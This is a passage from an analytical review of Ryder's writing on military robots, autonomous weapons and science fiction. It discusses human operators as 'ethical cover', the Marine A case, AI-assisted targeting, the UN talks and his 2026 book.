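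Little of this is convincing. As with Rico's feeling of freedom in *Starship Troopers*, nothing could count against Ryder's theory. His hopes for the robot also need evidence. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that there is no evidence that AI targeting under Project Maven, the American programme behind the Maven software, reduced harm or improved accuracy.

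The word "should" is also wrong, at least in law. Shereshevsky explains that the law of war does not require an army to attack every lawful target. Armies often hold back for moral or practical reasons, or because they cannot attack everything. Software changes this by finding targets much faster. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might find a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system could produce fifty a day. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany fear that this will cause far more destruction without breaking the law.

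This is the strongest recent reason for keeping a person in charge, provided that the person can decline a lawful target. Even software that identified enemy soldiers perfectly would not settle whether to kill a particular soldier on a particular day. Shereshevsky acknowledges that the argument about restraint is theoretical. One remedy he and Shany propose is stricter legal limits on civilian harm in AI-assisted strikes. Allowing an operator to refuse targets might not be enough when fifty arrive every day.

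### Marine A

Ryder's reasoning about the smoker would also justify killing a wounded prisoner, who might fight again one day, but that is a crime. Ryder comes close to defending such a killing when he discusses Alexander Blackman, a Royal Marine known as Marine A, who killed a wounded Taliban fighter in Afghanistan in 2011. He puts the word "crimes" in quotation marks and asks what might have happened to allied troops if Blackman had not acted. He treats the case as another example of soldiers found guilty "for behaving exactly as programmed".

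By contrast, the Court of Appeal's *Blackman, R. v* (2017) describes how a helicopter had badly wounded the man and Blackman's patrol had taken his weapons. Blackman had him moved out of view of a surveillance camera, waited until the helicopter had gone, and shot him in the chest. Nobody had ordered him to do it, and he knew it was against the rules. He told his men that it should go no further and said, "I've just broke the Geneva Convention".

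A court martial convicted him of murder in 2013. In 2017 the appeal judges reduced this to manslaughter because he had had an adjustment disorder, a recognised medical condition, at the time. He had sixteen men at a post that previously had twenty-five. They patrolled for five to ten hours a day, usually in heat above 50 degrees, carrying at least a hundred pounds of equipment. Insurgents had thrown two grenades at him about a month before the shooting, and had killed his junior officer. The judges found that the disorder had impaired his self-control and his judgement about the need to keep to the forces' standards.

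So Blackman killed when his training gave way, which is the opposite of what Ryder needs to show. Ryder mentions the manslaughter verdict in a note but does not discuss the reasons for it. The Court of Appeal sentenced Blackman to seven years and said he kept a "substantial responsibility" for the killing, so the judges did not have to choose between treating him as a free agent and treating him as a robot. *Bad Criminal Law in the Alexander Blackman Case (With Addendum)* (Opinio Juris, 2017) calls the ruling "profoundly unconvincing", but the original murder verdict would support Ryder's argument even less.

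One part of the case does help him. Blackman felt that his superiors had given him no support, and two colonels disagreed about whether he was right. The judges did not settle the dispute, because only his perception mattered to his state of mind. The court martial had acquitted the two other marines on trial, so only Blackman went to prison.

### Why the military keeps the operator

Even if an operator adds little, the military may keep them to catch the machine's mistakes, or because it doesn't trust the software yet, rather than to take the blame. People can be bad at catching such mistakes. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and Kahn and colleagues say that its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian but the crew rejected this. Still, the military may sincerely intend an operator as a safeguard even if the operator turns out to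 be a poor one. To show that blame is the main purpose, Ryder would need evidence of what military planners intended, or a record of operators being punished for the system's errors. In one well-known case that counts against him, the Pentagon punished nobody after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

Ryder is more convincing if "ethical cover" means something milder, that a person in the loop lets officials say a human being decided, whether or not anyone is ever punished. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the retired American general David Petraeus said he believed this about the strike on the school in Minab, while the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished. He may well be right, but his statement leaves open how long that person had, what they could see, and what would have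 happened if they had refused.

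## Writing for general readers and the 2026 book

Ryder has also written about military robots for general readers. In March 2019, seven months before he submitted his thesis, The Conversation published his article *Killer robots already exist, and they've been here a very long time*. The Independent reprinted it that April as *Killer robots are not science fiction* (Ryder, 2019) and described him as an associate lecturer in philosophy. The article already contains the human alibi argument. Ryder also claims in it that armies have used autonomous weapons for so long that there is little point in asking whether they should. He wants people to ask instead how and why armies use them, and what part a human should play.

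### How old killer robots are

The article was a response to ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. Early in 2019 the US Army asked companies for technology to help the crews of combat vehicles find, identify and engage targets at least three times as fast as they could by hand. The request caused alarm about killer robots, and the Defense Department said that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. But Ryder wrote that the human's role in ATLAS was "merely to act as ethical cover in case things go wrong".

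He was judging a system that barely existed. The Army had only just approached industry, so there were no crews to study. He also missed a better argument, that the public statement made a stronger commitment than the department's policy. The department's directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve every shot.

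Ryder starts his history with the proximity fuse of the Second World War, which he says sometimes took the human out of the loop completely. The fuse was a small radio in the nose of a shell that sent out a signal and set off the shell when the echo from a nearby aircraft was strong enough. Gunners had previously set a timer and hoped that the shell would burst at the right moment. Ryder is right that the fuse made shells much more effective and took over the judgement of when they should burst, but gunners still chose the aircraft and fired.

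Ryder next discusses the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worked on anti-aircraft fire during the same war with the engineer Julian Bigelow. They compared an aircraft's actual path with the predicted path and used the difference to correct the next prediction. This "feedback loop" became a central idea of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ryder says that it allowed the military to pre-empt human decisions. Wiener's predictor never went into service, though, and it was designed to calculate where to aim. After the war, Wiener turned against military research, and in 1947 he published a letter refusing to share his work with an engineer developing missiles.

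The third example is SWORDS, a small tracked vehicle with a machine gun, which the US Army sent to Iraq in 2007. The date is correct, but a soldier had to steer each vehicle and fire its gun by remote control, so SWORDS is not a robot even by Ryder's broad definition. The Army also does not appear to have used the guns in combat.

Ryder is right that weapons that do some of their own targeting are about eighty years old, but he could have chosen better examples. Joshua Hughes, a law researcher who studied at Lancaster at the same time, uses the narrower meaning of an autonomous weapon, one that selects its own targets, in his thesis, *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control in an age of autonomous robotic warfare* (2020). Neither the fuse nor SWORDS does that. A stronger candidate is the American Mark 24 torpedo, which from 1943 used microphones to home in on German submarines. Hughes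 gives the example of heat-seeking missiles in Lancaster University's *My Research Journey*.

Even so, an aircrew dropped the torpedo where they already believed there was a submarine, and there was little else nearby for it to hit. Software that searches a town for people to attack has far more to decide and can make far worse mistakes. By counting a fuse, a torpedo and such software as robots, Ryder makes the newest weapons seem more familiar than they are.

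He also blurs the difference between taking pilots out of the aircraft and taking them out of the decision. He writes that the next phase is to remove the human completely, because it hurts governments politically when their own soldiers die. But a drone crew thousands of miles away is already safe, so this only explains why governments want pilots out of the aircraft. If Ryder is right that officials need someone to take the blame, they have a reason to keep the crew.

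Governments have not settled whether to allow such weapons. A week of UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The talks were held under a weapons convention ratified by 128 countries, any one of which can block a decision. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, which both want more freedom to develop these weapons. When the Pentagon revised its directive in 2023, it kept the wording about appropriate human judgement and did not ban autonomous weapons.

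Many of these countries want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, an option that Ryder's choice between "how" and "whether" leaves out. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed this approach since 2021. Its proposal would ban weapons that are too unpredictable and those designed to target people, and restrict the others, for example by limiting where and for how long they can operate. Such rules would still allow homing torpedoes. Ryder ends by telling readers to prepare for the consequences of autonomy, but he does not suggest any rules.

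### Fiction for defence ministries, and Warhammer

In 2019 France announced it would recruit science fiction writers to imagine threats its officers might miss, and in 2023 the British Ministry of Defence published a set of short stories about future technology. In *How governments are using science fiction to predict potential threats*, Ryder (2023) suggests four subjects such projects might consider.

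The first is super soldiers. Besides the powered suits of *Starship Troopers* and *The Forever War*, he describes the Space Marines of Warhammer 40,000, who have a second heart and a third lung and lose touch with what made them human. He says the battle computer in *The Forever War* can blow up soldiers who disobey, although the passage he quotes in his thesis is about keeping the enemy from capturing them.

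His second subject is drones, and his example is *Ender's Game*. Ryder calls drone warfare a logical continuation of the computerisation of daily life. He also mentions Ukraine's naval drones. Their operators are fighting another country's navy, whereas operators of the Reapers he usually writes about hunt terror suspects.

The third subject is bioengineering, which Ryder discusses through Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Dogs of War* (2017). Its hero is an engineered dog who follows orders without question until he discovers that his masters are not the good guys. Ryder compares him with Kuno, a real British military dog that won an animal bravery medal for saving soldiers in Afghanistan. He then asks whether working animals should have enhancements too, to reduce the risks and make them better at their jobs. This is odd, because his thesis criticises the scientists in *Man Plus* for reasoning the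 same way, asking how to improve a body without asking whether they should.

The last subject is drugs and other ways of changing behaviour. Ryder pairs Philip K. Dick's novels and the film *Serenity* (2005), in which a government drugs a whole planet to make people compliant, with MK-ULTRA, the CIA's programme of illegal experiments on people. He says a Senate hearing made MK-ULTRA public in 1977. The hearing revealed much of the detail, but official inquiries had already exposed the CIA's drug tests in 1975.

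Most of these examples do not suit the purpose Ryder gives them. Defence ministries hire novelists to imagine what an enemy might do, but the computer that blows up its own side, the obedient dog and the CIA's experiments are all about what a state does to those under its own control. Ministries may not want to commission such stories, but these stories are more valuable, since officers already have good reasons to study the enemy.

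Ryder also argues that science fiction has a good record of prediction. He says that Arthur C. Clarke predicted the internet in 1964, and that Isaac Asimov predicted in 1983 that modern life would become impossible without computers. But two successes are weak evidence unless we know how many predictions failed. In 1964 Clarke also expected people to breed intelligent apes as servants. Ryder concedes that nobody can predict the future completely, and his discussion of his four subjects does not depend on Clarke having been right.

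His writing on Warhammer is more cheerful. In an October 2024 article for The Conversation, he gave five reasons for counting Warhammer 40,000 as great science fiction (Ryder, 2024). He also wrote an essay for *Sci Phi Journal* with the philosopher Thomas Arnold and Michael Dunn, both researchers at Heidelberg University, about the first academic conference on Warhammer. The three began planning it with a fourth colleague in early 2024. They would have been happy with a dozen academics, but got almost sixty talks. Some speakers had used the game to help treat veterans with post-traumatic stress, and a former prisoner described how it had helped him cope with prison.

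The essay contains the clearest defence of using such an extreme fictional world to think about the real one. Ryder and colleagues say that arguments about climate change or gender quickly become personal, so people may reason better about an invented case in which they have nothing at stake. They try this approach on Warhammer's worlds of the dead, which they interpret using the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe's idea of necropolitics, the politics of who may live and who must die.

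This is a good reason to start a discussion with Warhammer, and teachers use invented cases in the same way. But the same essay praises the game's universe for being alien to conventional morality, and the further that universe is from ordinary life, the less our judgements about it apply to a real army. Someone who has decided that the Imperium is monstrous still has to find out what a real government has done before judging it.

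### The podcast and the research network

Ryder did some of this public work with Hughes, who led a research network called Technology, Terrorism and Armed Conflict in the 21st Century. Hughes set it up in February 2017 with money from the same doctoral partnership that paid for Ryder's thesis. According to Lancaster University, Hughes ran the network's website and two reading groups, one online and one in person. In his own account of his career, Hughes says that he and Ryder set up the network together, but Ryder's Lancaster University entry for the network lists him only as a contributor, from November 2017.

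In February 2019 Ryder and Hughes started *In The Zone* (Ryder and Hughes, 2019), a weekly podcast of discussions and interviews with researchers from Lancaster and elsewhere in north-west England. That October they recorded *Terrorism and technology* (Ryder, Hughes and Mutton, 2019) with Rosie Mutton. Lancaster University's *Dr Joshua Hughes* also lists two talks they hosted in spring 2019, one on electronic voting and one on war games and the dehumanisation of war. The second talk's subject is close to a theme of Ryder's book.

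Hughes knows the law and diplomacy that Ryder's articles mostly leave out. He attended a UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in 2016, and his doctorate is about how rules written for human fighters can apply to machines. He now works at the company Trilateral Research, where he has studied the use of AI in policing.

### *Science Fiction and the Future of War*

Ryder's *Science Fiction and the Future of War: Dangerous Visions* has a copyright date of 2027, but Routledge gives its publication date as 13 August 2026. Publishers often put the next year's date on books that come out in the second half of a year. A bookshop's advance listing gave the date as 7 September and priced the 240-page hardback at €192.20, so most copies will probably go to libraries. The book is in a Routledge series on conflict, security and technology, alongside titles on cybersecurity in Latvia and military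 design thinking, so it may reach people who study defence but don't read journals of literary criticism. The subtitle is also the title of Harlan Ellison's famous 1967 anthology, which includes stories by Pohl, Dick and Delany, all of whom Ryder discusses in his thesis.

Judging by their titles, at least six of the eight chapters develop earlier work:

| Chapter | Closest earlier work |
|---|---|
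| 1. Computerised Warfare | The article on *Limbo* and the thesis's history of computers in Vietnam |
| 2. Super Soldiers | The thesis chapter on powered suits and the article on Space Marines |
| 3. AI, Revolution, and the Computer-as-State | The thesis chapter on *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and *The Dispossessed* |
| 4. Surveillance and the Electronic Record | The thesis chapter on *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said* |
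| 5. Narratives of Control | Probably the thesis chapter on orders and language |
| 6. Drones and Autonomous Weapons | The article on *Ender's Game* |
| 7. Biotechnology | Only a few paragraphs in the 2023 article |
| 8. The Cult of the Machine | No obvious single source |

Biotechnology is the clearest addition. The last chapter's subject is less clear, but its title would suit Warhammer's Adeptus Mechanicus, a priesthood of engineers who worship a machine god. The word "biopolitics" was in the thesis's subtitle but is not in the book's title or chapter headings, a sensible change for readers who have not read Foucault.

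The range of fiction is also wider than in the thesis, which mostly covered the Vietnam period. Agenda Bookshop's listing for *Science Fiction and the Future of War* names Kurt Vonnegut and three living novelists, Ann Leckie, John Scalzi and Tchaikovsky. Ryder has also added Eric Frank Russell's *Wasp* (1957), in which one agent disrupts an enemy planet with stickers, rumours and threatening letters, much as a wasp in a car can make the driver crash. The agent uses hardly any advanced technology, so *Wasp* is a useful contrast with novels about all-powerful computers.

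The newer novels are well chosen for Ryder's question about responsibility. In Scalzi's *Old Man's War* (2005), people enlist at seventy-five and get young, engineered bodies with a computer in the head. Unlike the Space Marines, they keep their memories and sense of humour, which raises the question of whether soldiers whose bodies are rebuilt must also become instruments. Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013), the first book of the Imperial Radch trilogy, reverses the usual arrangement by giving the machine a conscience and making humans its equipment. The narrator was once a warship's AI that controlled thousands of human bodies. It obeys an order to kill an officer it loves, then seeks revenge on the ruler who gave the order. In *Dogs of War*, the dog's implants reward him for pleasing his master, and people later have to decide how far he is to blame for what he did. This novel comes closest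 to Ryder's picture of the soldier whom an army programs and then puts on trial.

### Technological utopianism and the gamification of war

Lancaster University lists technological utopianism among Ryder's main concerns in the book. This is the belief that technology will solve problems that are really political or moral, such as how to fight a war without killing the wrong people. The sensors on the Ho Chi Minh trail are a good example from his thesis. A more recent example, even closer to science fiction, is the powered armoured suit that the US Special Operations Command set out to build in 2013, which journalists compared with Iron Man's. The command gave up in 2019 without a suit that soldiers could wear in combat.

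Ryder has sometimes been too optimistic about machines himself. In the 2019 article he wrote that they are "far more efficient than human beings" and do not suffer from fatigue or stress, a point he repeated in his article on *Ender's Game*. But a machine that never tires can still have bad data, and it will then keep making the same mistake.

The other warning is about gamification, which normally means adding points, levels and rewards to something that is not a game. In war it can also mean that killing through a screen starts to feel like play. Ryder connects it with a blurred boundary between war and science fiction. *Ender's Game* is the obvious example, but real drone crews know they are not playing. US Air Force researchers have found post-traumatic stress among them, which suggests that the screen does not make killing feel unreal.

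Points and rewards are a more serious worry. By 2025 Ukraine was giving its drone units points for hits they could prove on video, and the units could exchange the points for new drones and other equipment. This is better evidence for Ryder's claim that militaries reward operators for killing than anything in his articles. But Ukraine also offered far more points for helping to capture a soldier than for killing one, so a scoring system can also encourage restraint, depending on what its designers reward.

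### Reception

The two endorsements on the publisher's page come from people who have worked with Ryder. Thomas Arnold, who calls the book "eminently relevant", co-wrote the Warhammer essay with Ryder. Joshua Hughes, who calls it "fascinating and well-researched", is the "podcast co-host, Josh Hughes" whom Ryder thanks in his thesis. Publishers often ask an author's colleagues for such quotes, and both men know the subject, but their praise is not independent evidence that the book is good. No independent review appears to have come out by early December 2026, which is normal less than four months after publication because academic journals can take a year or more to review a book.

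Hughes also writes that the effect of science fiction on warfare is "clear and significant". Officers certainly read it, and the US Marine Corps has put both *Starship Troopers* and *Ender's Game* on its reading lists. It is harder to show that a novel changed what an officer did. A historian could look for evidence in procurement files or in interviews with the people who commissioned the armoured suit. They may have been thinking of Heinlein, or they may just have wanted better protection for their troops.
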